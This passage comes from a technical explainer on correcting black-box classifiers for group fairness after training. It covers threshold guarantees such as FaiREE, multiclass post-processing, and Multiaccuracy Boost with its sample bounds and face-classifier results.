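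The correction can't repair this classifier. Everyone in a group has the same predicted label, so the correction can equalize the rates only by treating the whole population alike, which gives an error of 50%. Yet a classifier that used only the other feature would satisfy equalized odds with an error of 10%. Even an audit set of the entire population wouldn't help, because the predicted labels don't contain the information needed for the correction.

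If the vendor returned accurate scores, people in the first group would score 0.99 or 0.68, depending on the other feature, and people in the second would score 0.32 or 0.01. A threshold of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second would then reproduce the fair classifier with 10% error. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that if the scores are the best possible estimates of the probability of a positive label, correcting them afterwards does as well as the best fair classifier. Real scores never quite meet that condition. Woodworth and colleagues show that the correction can also fail if training limits the model to a few features, since the model may drop the one that matters. A client can at least check for the extreme case, in which nearly everyone in a group gets the same output and no threshold will help.

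### Thresholds with a guarantee in small samples

A client can allow for sampling error when choosing each group's threshold. Suppose a bank wants to approve at least 90% of a group's reliable borrowers. It takes n past borrowers from the group who repaid and sets the threshold at their lowest score. This threshold rejects more than 10% of reliable borrowers only if none of the n came from the lowest-scoring 10%. The probability of that is at most 0.9ⁿ, which is 4.7% for n = 29. So 29 borrowers who repaid give the bank 95% confidence that it will meet its target.

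The calculation uses only the ranking of the scores, so it works for any distribution, as long as the audit borrowers are a random sample of the people the bank will see. But one unusually low scorer can pull the threshold down and let in many people who will default. With 46 positive cases, the bank could use the second-lowest score and have the same confidence.

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, extend this reasoning to the gap between two groups. For equal opportunity, their algorithm works as follows:

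1. Sort the audit scores within each cell.
2. Consider pairs of thresholds, each at the score of some positive case in its group. If a threshold is at the k-th lowest of n positive scores, the share of the group's positives that it misses follows a known distribution, Beta(k, n − k + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores. From this, compute an upper limit on the probability that the true positive rates differ by more than α.
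3. Keep the pairs for which this probability is at most δ.
4. Estimate the overall error of each remaining pair, now using the negative cases as well, and choose the lowest.

For at least one pair to qualify, each group needs log(δ/2) / log(1 − α) positive cases, rounded up. Equalized odds needs log(δ/4) / log(1 − α) in all four cells. At 95% confidence, the minimums are:

| Largest gap allowed | Equal opportunity: positive cases per group | Equalized odds: cases in every cell |
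|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 42 |
| 5 points | 72 | 86 |
| 2 points | 183 | 217 |

These numbers are too low for a useful correction. The figure of 36 repeats the bank's calculation, with the 5% risk split between two groups. It guarantees that some pair of thresholds qualifies, but that pair may set each group's threshold at that group's highest positive score. This would reject almost everyone, and the true positive rates would be nearly equal because both would be close to zero. Keeping both rates around 80% and within 10 points of each other takes about 120 positive cases per group, according to the bell-curve approximation.

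Choosing the best of many pairs also raises the requirement. The 95% confidence applies to each pair separately, so the chosen pair could look good only by luck. To account for this, Li and colleagues divide δ by the number of qualifying pairs, much like a Bonferroni correction. With 40 qualifying pairs, the minimum for a 10-point gap rises from 36 to 71.

On simulated data with 1,000 examples and an allowed gap of 8 points in true positive rates between groups, FaiREE kept the gap below 7.3 points in 95% of runs. An earlier method that also sets group thresholds, but doesn't allow for sampling error, had an average gap of 11.7 points and exceeded 26.5 in the worst 5% of runs. Its accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 62.1% for FaiREE. The equalized-odds correction had an average gap of 6.1 points but exceeded 14.6 in the worst 5% of runs, and its accuracy was only 47.2%.

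On real data, a tight tolerance can make a classifier less accurate than giving everyone the same label, or barely more accurate. On census data, the equalized-odds version of FaiREE predicted income with 84.5% accuracy when it allowed a 10-point gap, but only 51.2% when it allowed 7 points. Labelling everyone a low earner would have been much more accurate, since about three-quarters of the people are low earners. On a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, FaiREE kept the gap in true positive rates below 6.6 points in 95% of runs, while the gap reached 17.9 points under the equalized-odds correction. But FaiREE's accuracy was 71.7%, and approving everyone would have been 70% accurate with no gap, because 70% of the borrowers are good risks.

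### More than two outcomes

Many classifiers choose between more than two labels, so the correction needs many more probabilities. *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) extends the linear program to this case. For each group, it replaces p₁ and p₀ with a table of probabilities, one for every combination of original and final label. Multiplying this table by the classifier's table of error rates gives the group's new error rates, so the problem is still a linear program. With C labels and G groups, the tables contain C² × G probabilities. For two groups, that is 18 with three labels and 50 with five.

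They corrected models on four real datasets, requiring every type of error to be equally common in both groups. When they fitted and measured the correction on the same people, the gap disappeared every time. They then fitted it on 80% of each dataset and measured it on the other 20%, rotating through the data:

| Task | Records | Probabilities | Accuracy | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
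| Passing the bar exam | 22,406 | 18 | 88% → 83% | 0.11 → 0.01 |
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 5,875 | 18 | 93% → 82% | 0.04 → 0.05 |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 18 | 74% → 61% | 0.07 → 0.16 |
| Weight category | 1,490 | 50 | 78% → 41% | 0.05 → 0.07 |

The correction narrowed the gap on new people only in the largest dataset. In the other three, it made the classifier less accurate and less fair. The original gaps in those three were small, at 4 to 7 points, so sampling error could easily outweigh any improvement.

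Sampling error probably doesn't explain everything in the table. In the weight data, each cell had about 120 people on average during fitting, enough to measure a typical rate to within about 4 points. Yet accuracy fell from 73% on these people to 41% on new people. Putzel and Lee suspect that rare outcomes or the small sample caused the drop. But a 32-point drop seems too large for that explanation, and something else about the experiment may have contributed.

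On simulated datasets of 1,000 examples with three possible outcomes, the correction did worst when the classifier was close to guessing for the smaller groups or when some outcomes were rare. When the program minimized overall error, 30% of its solutions stopped predicting at least one outcome. Giving every cell equal weight reduced this to 0.2% but lowered overall accuracy somewhat.

Putzel and Lee warn that always taking the most likely final label, instead of choosing at random, can restore the classifier's original predictions. This would happen in the bank's case, where the most likely outcome for every applicant in group A is to keep the original label.

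### Six corrections on a college's records

McConvey and colleagues compared the methods on a replica of the Ontario college's warning system, using 42,138 labelled records to set up the corrections and the same number to test them. A shortage of labels therefore can't explain the poor results for the large groups.

One method tuned a single threshold for all groups. It changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points and barely reduced the gaps between groups, since moving a shared threshold shifts every group's predictions in the same direction. Another method fitted a separate adjustment to each group's scores. It changed 23 of the 42,138 test predictions when the groups were age bands, and none when they were based on gender or residency. The researchers had already calibrated the scores to match actual completion rates, so an adjustment aimed mainly at accuracy could improve almost nothing, even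 though error rates still differed between groups.

The method that set thresholds so that about half of each group got the label "likely to succeed" also had plenty of data. Setting such thresholds requires only scores and group membership, not true labels. The true positive rate fell from 98% to 50% for international students and from 92% to 63% for domestic students because the target of about half was far below the share of each group that had the label before.

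A fourth method flipped predictions until the groups' true positive rates differed by no more than 5 points. For gender, it met this limit by predicting that almost every student would succeed. The system then missed 84% of the women who did not finish, up from 56%, and 73% of the men who did not finish, up from 41%. When the researchers applied the same limit to residency, the method labelled every student as at risk. They had to relax the limit to 10 points, and the method then changed only 76 predictions.

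The researchers also reran the two methods that had favoured international students because they were the smaller group, this time favouring the group with the lower rate of positive predictions. The method that relabels borderline cases reduced the gap in positive predictions between international and domestic students from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6. It also missed 49.9% of the domestic students who needed help, up from 43.8%. The other method changed nothing, because its rules could act only on a minority.

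The data can't show whether any method helped the 42 test students of unknown gender. Relabelling borderline cases correctly identified one more of the 18 who finished, but wrongly labelled three more of the 24 who didn't as likely to succeed. The 95% interval for the group's true positive rate went from 43–88% to 50–93%, and the two ranges largely overlap. The flipping method got all 18 right by labelling 34 of the 42 students likely to succeed, including 16 of the 24 who didn't finish. The researchers' bootstrap interval for its true positive rate runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 82% to 100%.

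McConvey and colleagues wanted to test a seventh method but found that its published form handles only two groups. They estimated that running it would take months of computing even for residency, which has two groups.

### When the client doesn't know a person's group

Most of these corrections need each new person's group, because the client has to know which threshold or probability to apply. A bank may have collected this information for its audit set but not from new applicants. One way around the problem is to estimate group membership from other information. (The method in the next section avoids it by correcting errors without using group labels at all.)

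Xian and colleagues use language models to estimate group and label probabilities, including closed models that return only words and their probabilities. For equalized odds, they ask the model how likely each person is to have a positive label, and how likely the person is to belong to each group if the label is positive or negative. They use the answers to estimate the probability of each combination of group and label. They then adjust these estimates using labelled examples and train a small fair classifier on the adjusted estimates. The method needs group labels for the training examples but not for the people it later classifies.

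Having the model predict the group as well as the true label usually worked better than having it predict the true label alone. It made little difference when the model predicted the group poorly, as with race in a dataset of criminal defendants. It also didn't help much in predicting occupations from biographies, because the predicted occupation already revealed a lot about the person's sex.

The method had an advantage with fewer than about 1,000 training labels, but in that comparison Xian and colleagues used 5,000 further labelled examples to choose between versions of the classifier with different balances of accuracy and fairness. A client with 500 labels in total couldn't do this. They also ran the comparison only on versions of Llama 3.1, whose internals are open, so that they could compare the model's answers with its internal representations. Their test of a closed model, OpenAI's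 GPT-4o from 2024, used 2,000 training and 2,000 validation labels for the same income task, and more for most of the others. They left results for equal true positive rates, which depend only on the positive cases, out of their discussion of sample size because those results varied so much between runs.

Even when the client knows a person's group, the law may not allow it to use that information. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which is almost exactly what setting a separate threshold for each group means. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex, and its regulations generally stop lenders from asking about either, with exceptions such as mortgages. According to McConvey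 and colleagues, Canadian law is more permissive because it allows institutions to use demographic data to promote equity and focuses more on discriminatory outcomes than on the use of the data. A college might therefore be free to use this kind of correction when a bank with an equally good audit set is not.

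## Learning where a classifier errs with Multiaccuracy Boost

A bank that doesn't know an applicant's race or sex usually knows their income, debts and credit history. If the classifier's errors follow patterns in those features, the bank can learn the patterns from its audit set and correct for them without using anyone's race or sex. Kim and colleagues' algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, does this by fitting a simple model to the classifier's errors, adjusting the scores, and repeating until the model finds no sizeable pattern.

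### Multiaccuracy

The algorithm works with residuals. The residual for person x is f(x) − y(x), the score minus the true label, so an applicant who scores 0.3 and repays has a residual of −0.7. A test, in this theory, is any function c that uses a person's features to assign them a number between −1 and 1. A classifier is multiaccurate for a class C of tests, with tolerance α, if

| average of c(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) | ≤ α for every test c in C,

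where the average is over the whole population.

The simplest tests set c to 1 for a group's members and 0 for everyone else. The average then equals the group's bias (its mean residual) times its share of the population. A given tolerance therefore allows a much larger bias in a small group than in a large one, as in Kearns and colleagues' bound.

A class can contain far more than a list of named groups. Kim and colleagues give the example of all decision trees of depth four, which sort people by their answers to up to four questions. This class covers every combination of race, sex and two other features, if those features are in the data. The class must still be limited, as Kearns and colleagues' families of groups are, because only a perfect classifier could pass every possible test.

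Low bias doesn't guarantee low error. Suppose half of a group's applicants repay, and the classifier gives 0.1 to everyone who repays and 0.9 to everyone who defaults. The average score of 0.5 matches the repayment rate, so the group's bias is zero, but its error is 100%.

### The algorithm

The client needs an audit set, query access to the classifier's scores, and an auditor, which is a simple learning algorithm that predicts residuals from features. Kim and colleagues used two kinds. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, and they used it for face images. For census and health records they used decision trees, limited to a depth of five in the census case. The client also chooses the tolerance α and a step size η. The algorithm then runs as follows:

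1. Divide people into those whose original score is above 0.5 and those whose score is 0.5 or below. This division stays fixed.
2. Compute the residuals of the current scores. Fit the auditor three times: to everyone, to the people above 0.5, and to the people at or below it. Each fit produces a function h(x) that predicts the residual.
3. For each h, average h(x) × (f(x) − y(x)) over the audit examples, counting people outside its part as zero. If the largest of the three averages is at most α, stop.
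4. Otherwise, take the h with the largest average and multiply the odds of everyone in its part of the population by e^(−ηh(x)). Return to step 2 with fresh labelled examples.

The odds are f/(1 − f), so a score of 0.8 means odds of 4. When h is negative, the scores are too low and the update raises them.

The division in step 1 catches errors that cancel out across the whole group. In the example of the reversed scores, the applicants who scored above 0.5 all defaulted, so their average residual is +0.9, and those below 0.5 all repaid, so theirs is −0.9. An audit of the whole group finds no bias, but auditing each side separately finds both errors.

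This example uses invented numbers and ignores sampling error. A fifth of a bank's applicants have short credit histories. The classifier gives each of them a score of 0.40 and so rejects them all, but 70% would repay. Everyone else's scores are right on average. The auditor is a tree that splits on the length of the credit history, so it predicts a residual of 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30 for applicants with short histories and zero for the rest. The average in step 3 is 0.2 × (−0.30) × (−0.30) = 0.018. This exceeds α = 0.01, so the algorithm continues. With η = 1, the group's odds rise from 0.667 to 0.667 × e^0.30 = 0.900, which is a score of 0.474.

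| Audit | Group's score | Bias | Average of h × residual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | −30.0 points | 0.0180 | Update |
| 2 | 0.474 | −22.6 points | 0.0102 | Update |
| 3 | 0.530 | −17.0 points | 0.0058 | Stop |

After two updates the bank approves the whole group, and the group's error falls from 70% to 30%.

The run stops with a bias of 17 points, more than a tolerance of 0.01 seems to allow, because of how h is scaled. A regression auditor returns the size of the bias, so the average in step 3 is the group's share times the bias squared. If h were −1 for the group and 0 elsewhere, the average would be 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.034, and the algorithm would continue. A client who wants the guarantee for groups should therefore rescale h so that its largest value is 1 or −1 before comparing the average with α.

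To score a new applicant, the bank queries the vendor's model once and applies the saved corrections:

log-odds of new score = log-odds of original score − η × (sum of h(x) over the updates that apply to x).

This has the same form as the learned offset in *FRAPPÉ*, except that the offset applies to log-odds. A client who gets only labels first has to convert them to scores between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for "will repay" and 0.2 for "will default". Scores of exactly 0 and 1 won't work because their odds are zero and infinity, which multiplication can't change.

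For the face images, Kim and colleagues used a variant in which the auditor predicts 1/(1 − f(x) − y(x)) instead of the residual. This is the slope of the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how poorly scores fit the labels. Using the slope puts much more weight on confident mistakes. For a person with a negative label, increasing the score from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the residual from 0.5 to 0.9 but the slope from 2 to 10.

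### What the auditor can find without group labels

The algorithm doesn't use group labels. The auditor only needs features that differ between the people the classifier gets wrong and the people it gets right. For example, if a face classifier often fails on dark-skinned women and the image features carry some information about skin tone and sex, a regression on those features can predict high residuals for these women.

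This also limits what the auditor can find. If two groups of applicants look identical in every feature the bank holds, no auditor can correct one without changing the other. The errors must also follow a pattern that the class of tests can express. In a variation on Kearns and colleagues' example, the scores are too high for Black men and white women and equally too low for Black women and white men. If the four groups are the same size, a linear auditor with no term for the combination of race and sex finds nothing. A tree of depth two can express the pattern, but ordinary software may still miss it because it chooses one split at a time, and neither race nor sex alone predicts the errors. The theory assumes that the auditor reliably finds a nearly best test in its class, but practical auditors don't always do so.

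A client may want a guarantee for a particular group whose labels it doesn't have. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, derive one for a client who can guess group membership from other features. If the guess is wrong for a share e of the whole population, then

weighted bias of true group ≤ weighted bias of guessed group + min( e, √(e × MSE) ),

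where the weighted bias is the group's bias times its share, ignoring sign, and MSE is the classifier's mean squared residual. Take e = 0.02 and an MSE of 0.15. The extra term is 0.02, which adds about 10 points to the possible bias of a group that makes up 21% of the population, and 40 points for a group that makes up 5%.

The bound is thus weakest for small groups, and guesses about who belongs to a small group can also look better than they are. Bharti and colleagues report an error of only 2.7% for guessing who is a Black woman in census data on working adults in California. But Black women are roughly 3% of the state's population, so a rule that never put anyone in the group would have about the same error.

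### When low bias means low error

Kim and colleagues prove that multiaccuracy does limit a group's error if the class contains a good enough test. Let S be a group that makes up at least a share γ of the population. The ideal test for S is −1 for members with a positive label, +1 for members with a negative label, and 0 for everyone outside the group. If some test in the class differs from this ideal by at most τ on average, then

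error in S ≤ 2(α + τ) / γ.

The proof multiplies each group member's residual by the ideal test, which gives the distance between the score and the true label. This distance is never negative, and it is at least 1/2 for anyone the classifier mislabels, so its average over the population is at least half the group's error times γ. Multiaccuracy keeps the average for the real test below α, and replacing the real test with the ideal one adds at most τ, so the average for the ideal test is below α + τ.

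The bound depends on how accurate the test is. Suppose the test is zero outside the group but has the wrong sign for a share w of the group's members. Each wrong sign is a difference of 2, so τ = 2wγ and the bound becomes 2α/γ + 4w. For a group that makes up 21% of the population, a tolerance of 0.01 and a test that is wrong for 5% of members, the bound on the group's error is about 30%, while the test itself, used as a classifier, would have an error of 5%. The proposition is therefore informative only when a simple rule could already classify the group very well, and a client with such a rule might do better to use it directly.

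*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) shows that some condition of this kind is necessary. It proves that a predictor can be exactly multiaccurate while no rule based only on its scores has any positive correlation with the labels, even when a test in the class has a correlation of one half with them. Multiaccuracy removes the average errors that the tests can detect, but it doesn't ensure that people with higher scores are more likely to have a positive label.

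### The do-no-harm bound

A client also wants to know that the correction won't damage groups the classifier already serves well. Kim and colleagues prove that if the auditor's tests include membership of S and its negative, and α is at most βγ, then

new error in S ≤ 3 × (old error in S) + 4β.

The "do no harm" property still allows a group's error to rise substantially. For a group that makes up 21% of the population, setting β = 0.05 requires α to be about 0.01. An original error of 1% could then rise to 23%, and one of 10% could rise to 50%. If the original error is above about 27%, the limit exceeds 100%, as it does for the dark-skinned women in the 855-image test, whose original error was 39.8%. Keeping the group with 1% error below 5% would require β = 0.005 and α of about 0.001. Even with α at zero, the group's error could triple.

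A small example shows where the factor of three comes from. The classifier approves all 100 people in a group and 10 of them default, so its error is 10%. A correction then lowers the scores of 20 reliable borrowers to 0.5, which counts as a rejection, and leaves the other 80 people, including all the defaulters, at 1. The average score is now (20 × 0.5 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 0.90, which matches the 90% repayment rate. An audit therefore finds no bias, but the error has risen to 30%.

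This would take very bad luck, because a correction would have to lower the scores of reliable borrowers only, and by exactly enough to reject them. Kim and colleagues describe the bound as very pessimistic and don't expect error to rise at all, because every update reduces the average loss over the people it affects. But that average can fall while the loss rises for a small group among them, so the argument is weaker for small groups than for the population.

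The bound covers a group only if the auditor can test for exactly that group. An auditor that must infer race and sex from an image can test for "dark-skinned woman" only approximately, so the bound as stated doesn't apply to that group.

### How many labels the guarantee needs

The number of labels is the number of rounds times the number of labels in each round.

To limit the rounds, Kim and colleagues track the average cross-entropy loss, which is −log f(x) for a person with a positive label and −log(1 − f(x)) for a person with a negative one. They assume that each average in step 3 is accurate to within α/4 and that the algorithm updates whenever the measured average is at least 3α/4. The true average is then at least α/2, and an update with step size η lowers the loss by at least

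η × (α/2 − η).

This is largest when η = α/4, which gives a reduction of α²/16. The loss can't fall below zero, so if it starts at L, the algorithm stops after at most 16L/α² rounds. With L = 0.3 and α = 0.01, that is 48,000 rounds.

Each round needs enough labels to estimate the average for every test in the class at once. Kim and colleagues summarize the size of the class by its dimension d(C), which they define as a number for which roughly

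( d(C) + log(1/δ) ) / α²

random labels are enough to bring all the estimates within α of the truth, with probability 1 − δ. For a finite class, d(C) can be the logarithm of the number of tests. For yes-or-no tests it can be the VC dimension, which is 101 for all groups that a weighted sum of 100 features and a cutoff can define. For tests with graded values it can be the metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of tests needed to have one close to every member of the class.

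The labels must be fresh in each round because the current scores already depend on the earlier ones. Multiplying rounds by labels per round gives a total of about

L × d(C) / α⁴,

without constants and logarithms. For the group of 21% with β = 0.05, α is about 0.01 and 1/α⁴ is 100 million. With L = 0.3 and a dimension of only 1, the total is 30 million labels. For 100 tests, whose dimension is 4.6, it is about 140 million. Putting back the constant of 16 from the proof, and using Hoeffding's inequality for the accuracy of α/4, raises the figure for 100 tests to roughly 300 billion.

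Because of the fourth power, small groups also need many more labels. For a fixed β, halving a group's share halves the required α, which takes 16 times as many labels. In Woodworth and colleagues' bound for the equalized-odds correction, halving the smallest cell's share only doubles the number of labels.

For a small audit set of 855 labels, the same calculation gives an α of about 0.14, assuming a dimension of 1 and L = 0.3 and ignoring constant factors. That allows a bias of 64 points in a group that makes up 21% of the population, and the do-no-harm limit exceeds 250%. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee with a few hundred labels, or even a few hundred thousand.

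### Why the bound is so loose

Kim and colleagues say that their sample bound is generic and that they did not try to optimize it. Much of the excess comes from the number of rounds, because the proof assumes that each update makes the smallest possible progress, while early updates usually correct the largest errors. If the average in step 3 is 0.1, a well-chosen step can lower the loss by about 0.1²/4 = 0.0025, which is 400 times the guaranteed minimum for α = 0.01.

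The proof also uses tiny steps. In the credit example, a step size of α/4 = 0.0025 would take more than 500 rounds to bring the group's score from 0.40 to 0.50, while a step size of 1 took two. Kim and colleagues used a step size of 1 for their census experiment, and their runs on real data stopped after 5, 7 and 50 rounds. They also prove that, for the variant based on the slope of the loss, the number of rounds needed grows only with log(1/α). That result depends on the auditor predicting the slope accurately. When it can't, the variant stops, possibly with large errors left.

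Drawing fresh labels for every round is another large cost, and clients with small audit sets rarely pay it. Splitting 855 images across five rounds would leave 171 per round, including about 37 dark-skinned women. Kim and colleagues suggest using all the labels in every round and adding noise to limit overfitting, and the algorithm in *Multigroup Robustness* (2024) also audits its whole dataset each time. (A later section covers the risks of reusing labels.)

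With a short list of known groups, a client can avoid rounds altogether. Bharti and colleagues describe a method that adds one number per group to the original score and chooses the numbers by ordinary regression:

new score = f(x) + λ₁g₁(x) + λ₂g₂(x) + …,

where each g is 1 for a group's members and 0 for others. Minimizing the squared error makes the bias of every listed group exactly zero on the data used for fitting. On new people, some bias returns because the λs are estimates. The client also needs either group labels or good guesses at them, which Multiaccuracy Boost was meant to avoid.

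More recent theory reduces the 1/α⁴ to 1/α². Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, analyse an algorithm that goes through the labelled examples once, predicting each label before learning it and then adjusting its scoring rule. It achieves multiaccuracy with about log|C|/α² labels, where |C| is the number of tests. The algorithm doesn't start from a vendor's classifier, so the result doesn't show how to preserve a good model's accuracy.

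Stronger conditions need more labels. For small α, Lu and colleagues find that also requiring the scores to be calibrated across the whole population adds a term of about 1/α^2.5. For multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives a total of about 1/α³.

A better algorithm can reduce the number of labels needed for multiaccuracy alone from billions to tens or hundreds of thousands, but not to a few hundred. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, prove that with n labels, no method can guarantee a tolerance smaller than a constant times √(VC dimension / n) for every possible population. If that constant were 1, reaching a tolerance of 0.01 with a VC dimension of 10 would take 100,000 labels. With 855 labels, the best guaranteed tolerance would be about 0.11, which still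 allows a bias of about 50 points in a group that makes up 21% of the population.

The remaining difference is between the worst possible population and a typical one. The bounds allow for residuals that vary as much as possible, whereas a fairly accurate classifier's residuals are mostly close to zero. If the average squared residual in the group of 21% is 0.1, then 855 labels measure the group's weighted bias with a standard error of √(0.21 × 0.1 / 855), or about 0.005. A 95% margin is then about 0.01, the tolerance for which the original bound requires tens of millions of labels. But this calculation works only for a single group that the client chose in advance. An auditor searches many possible patterns for the one that looks worst, and some of what it finds will be noise.

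The search needs fewer labels if the classifier's errors follow one strong, simple pattern, such as failing on most images of one kind. The penalty in ridge regression and the depth limit on a tree also restrict how much noise the auditor can fit. A client can't learn from the theorems whether its own classifier's errors follow such a pattern, so it has to measure the corrected classifier on a separate test set.

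## Tests of Multiaccuracy Boost with small audit sets

Kim and colleagues tested their algorithm on two face datasets, a census dataset, and a partly artificial set of health records. One of the face tests used only 855 labels for auditing, and they described it as a stress test of how well the method works with little data. The correction did far better in that test than the theorems guarantee, but some of the other results are weaker than they first appear.

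### Correcting a face classifier with 855 images

Kim and colleagues imitated the commercial products in *Gender Shades* by training their own classifier, an Inception-ResNet-v1 image network, to tell men from women. They trained it on more than 200,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. It was 98.4% accurate on CelebA test images, but CelebA has no race labels, so the classifier could have been much less accurate for some racial groups without the test showing it.

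Kim and colleagues tested Multiaccuracy Boost on PPB, Buolamwini and Gebru's dataset of 1,270 portraits of parliamentarians. They put 855 portraits in the audit set and 415 in the test set. The auditor was a ridge regression whose input was a short numerical code for each image instead of the raw pixels. The code came from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. They had trained the autoencoder on CelebA, so the correction needed few labels but relied on a large collection of other faces.

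For comparison, the researchers also used the same 855 images to retrain the classifier's last two layers, which had worked best among the retraining methods they tried. A client with black-box access couldn't do this, so the comparison shows roughly what the client loses by being unable to retrain the model.

The table gives each group's error on the test set, with the number of errors in parentheses:

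| Group | Test images | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 88 | 39.8% (35) | 12.5% (11) | 6.8% (6) |
| Dark-skinned men | 104 | 1.0% (1) | 2.9% (3) | 1.9% (2) |
| Light-skinned women | 97 | 5.2% (5) | 1.0% (1) | 1.0% (1) |
| Light-skinned men | 126 | 0.0% (0) | 0.8% (1) | 0.0% (0) |
| Everyone | 415 | 9.9% (41) | 3.9% (16) | 2.2% (9) |

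Kim and colleagues published only the percentages. The counts and group sizes are inferred whole numbers that reproduce those percentages. They also match the published rates for women, men, dark-skinned people and light-skinned people, except for one rate that differs by 0.1 percentage points.

The 95% Wilson intervals for the error rate on dark-skinned women are about 30% to 50% for the original classifier, 7% to 21% after the correction and 3% to 14% after retraining. The correction clearly helped. Even in the worst case the counts allow, where it fixed all 35 original errors but made 11 new ones, chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than once in a thousand tries. The correction still left dark-skinned women with an error rate more than four times that of any other group.

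It is less clear whether retraining was better for them, because it made only five fewer errors than the correction (six against 11). The test for a difference uses only the images that one method got right and the other got wrong. At best for retraining, its six errors were all among the correction's 11, so there were five images that only retraining got right and none that only the correction got right. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Across all 415 images, retraining's lead is statistically significant only if it made at most one error that the correction avoided, and the published rates aren't enough to tell whether it did.

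Error for dark-skinned men rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, a difference of two misclassified images. The confidence intervals are roughly 0.2% to 5.2% and 1.0% to 8.1%, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

The results come from a single split of one collection of official portraits, so they are weak evidence of how well the correction would work on other pictures, such as photographs that a bank's customers take with their phones. Some of the gain may also come from adapting a classifier trained on celebrity photographs to a new kind of picture. Kim and colleagues suggest that the method could be used to adapt a model to new data with few resources.

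### Why 855 labels were enough

The classifier's errors were concentrated among dark-skinned women. The audit set contained about 183 of them. If the error rates were the same in the audit set as in the test set, the classifier mislabelled about 73 of these women and about 12 of the other 672 people.

If the classifier was confident in its mistakes, so that each one has a residual close to 1 in size, the group's weighted bias is about 73/855, or 0.085, with a standard error of about 0.01. The bias was therefore roughly nine times the typical sampling error, so an auditor could search through many patterns and still find the real one. A group that makes up 2% of the audit set and has an error rate of 20% would have only 17 members and three or four errors. Its bias would be less than twice the typical sampling error, and an auditor could easily find a stronger pattern by chance.

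Of the 41 errors in the test set, 40 were women whom the classifier labelled as men. A client might have fixed many of them by raising the score required to label anyone a man, using a single threshold for the whole population. Kim and colleagues don't report a comparison with this approach, and its effect can't be calculated without the scores.

The test images with the largest predicted errors in each round offer some evidence that the auditor found more than a general bias against women. In the first round, the top three images showed women, both Black and white, while the images with the smallest predicted errors showed men in suits. In the second round, after one update, the top images all showed dark-skinned women. This is consistent with an auditor that first corrects for sex and then focuses on the group with the highest error, although a handful of images is limited evidence.

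### Smaller audit sets

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison between Multiaccuracy Boost and retraining with smaller audit sets. With all 855 labelled images, Multiaccuracy Boost was less accurate than retraining by 1.7 points overall and by 5.7 points for dark-skinned women. As the audit set shrank, the difference in accuracy moved in favour of Multiaccuracy Boost, both overall and for the groups with the most initial error. Multiaccuracy Boost must therefore have overtaken retraining somewhere below 855 images.

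That direction is plausible. The penalty in ridge regression limits how far each update can move the scores when there is little data, while two layers of an image network probably have many more weights to set. But the plot is weak evidence of where the crossover lies. Kim and colleagues don't state how many random subsets they drew at each size, and small subsets can vary a lot. If they used the same test images, the result for a single dark-skinned woman changes the plotted value for her group by 1.1 points. The plot also covers only one way of retraining, and a later section covers newer ones.

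### A less balanced set of faces

The other face test used LFW+a, a version of the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset. Its make-up is much closer to CelebA's. Kim and colleagues tested on 6,880 of its images but don't give the size of the audit set, so the experiment is better evidence of what the correction does than of how few labels it needs.

| Group | Share of images | Original | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retrained layers |
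|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 2.1% | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Black men | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Other women | 18.8% | 23.4% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Other men | 76.3% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Everyone, as published | 100% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 3.8% |

The published table appears to contain two mistakes. It gives the share of Black men as 18.8% and that of non-Black women as 2.7%, but the totals for women and for Black people add up only if those two numbers are swapped, as they are here. More importantly, the overall error of 4.1% for Multiaccuracy Boost is probably wrong. Weighting each group's error by its share gives about 4.9%, and the same calculation reproduces the other two overall figures to within a tenth of a percentage point.

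With 4.9%, the correction removed about 170 errors among women but added about 135 among men, whose error rose from 0.7% to 3.2%. The test included more than 5,400 men, so that rise can't be sampling error. Overall, the correction led to about 35 fewer errors on 6,880 images. Retraining reduced the error for women by the same amount but added about half as many errors among men, and its overall lead over the correction is too large to be chance.

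Kim and colleagues write that post-processing doesn't significantly affect groups that the classifier already served well. That fairly describes the PPB test, but not the LFW+a test, where the error rate for men more than quadrupled. The do-no-harm theorem allows an increase of that size.

For Black women, the correction beat retraining in this test. The error rates are consistent with 12 errors among 147 women after the correction and 17 after retraining, down from 30. The other face test also had a five-image difference, but in favour of retraining, so the two tests together don't show which method is better for the worst-served women.

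### The choice of image code

An auditor can find only patterns that its features capture, so Kim and colleagues tried three encodings of the images. One came from the autoencoder. The other two were the outputs of the classifier's last and second-to-last layers, which a client with black-box access couldn't obtain.

On PPB, the autoencoder version made 16 errors in total, the last-layer version 18 and the second-to-last-layer version 21. Of these errors, 11, 12 and 15 respectively were on dark-skinned women. Kim and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder worked best. They offer the reasonable explanation that a classifier trained to recognise sex may discard information about skin tone, whereas an autoencoder has to keep it to reconstruct the image.

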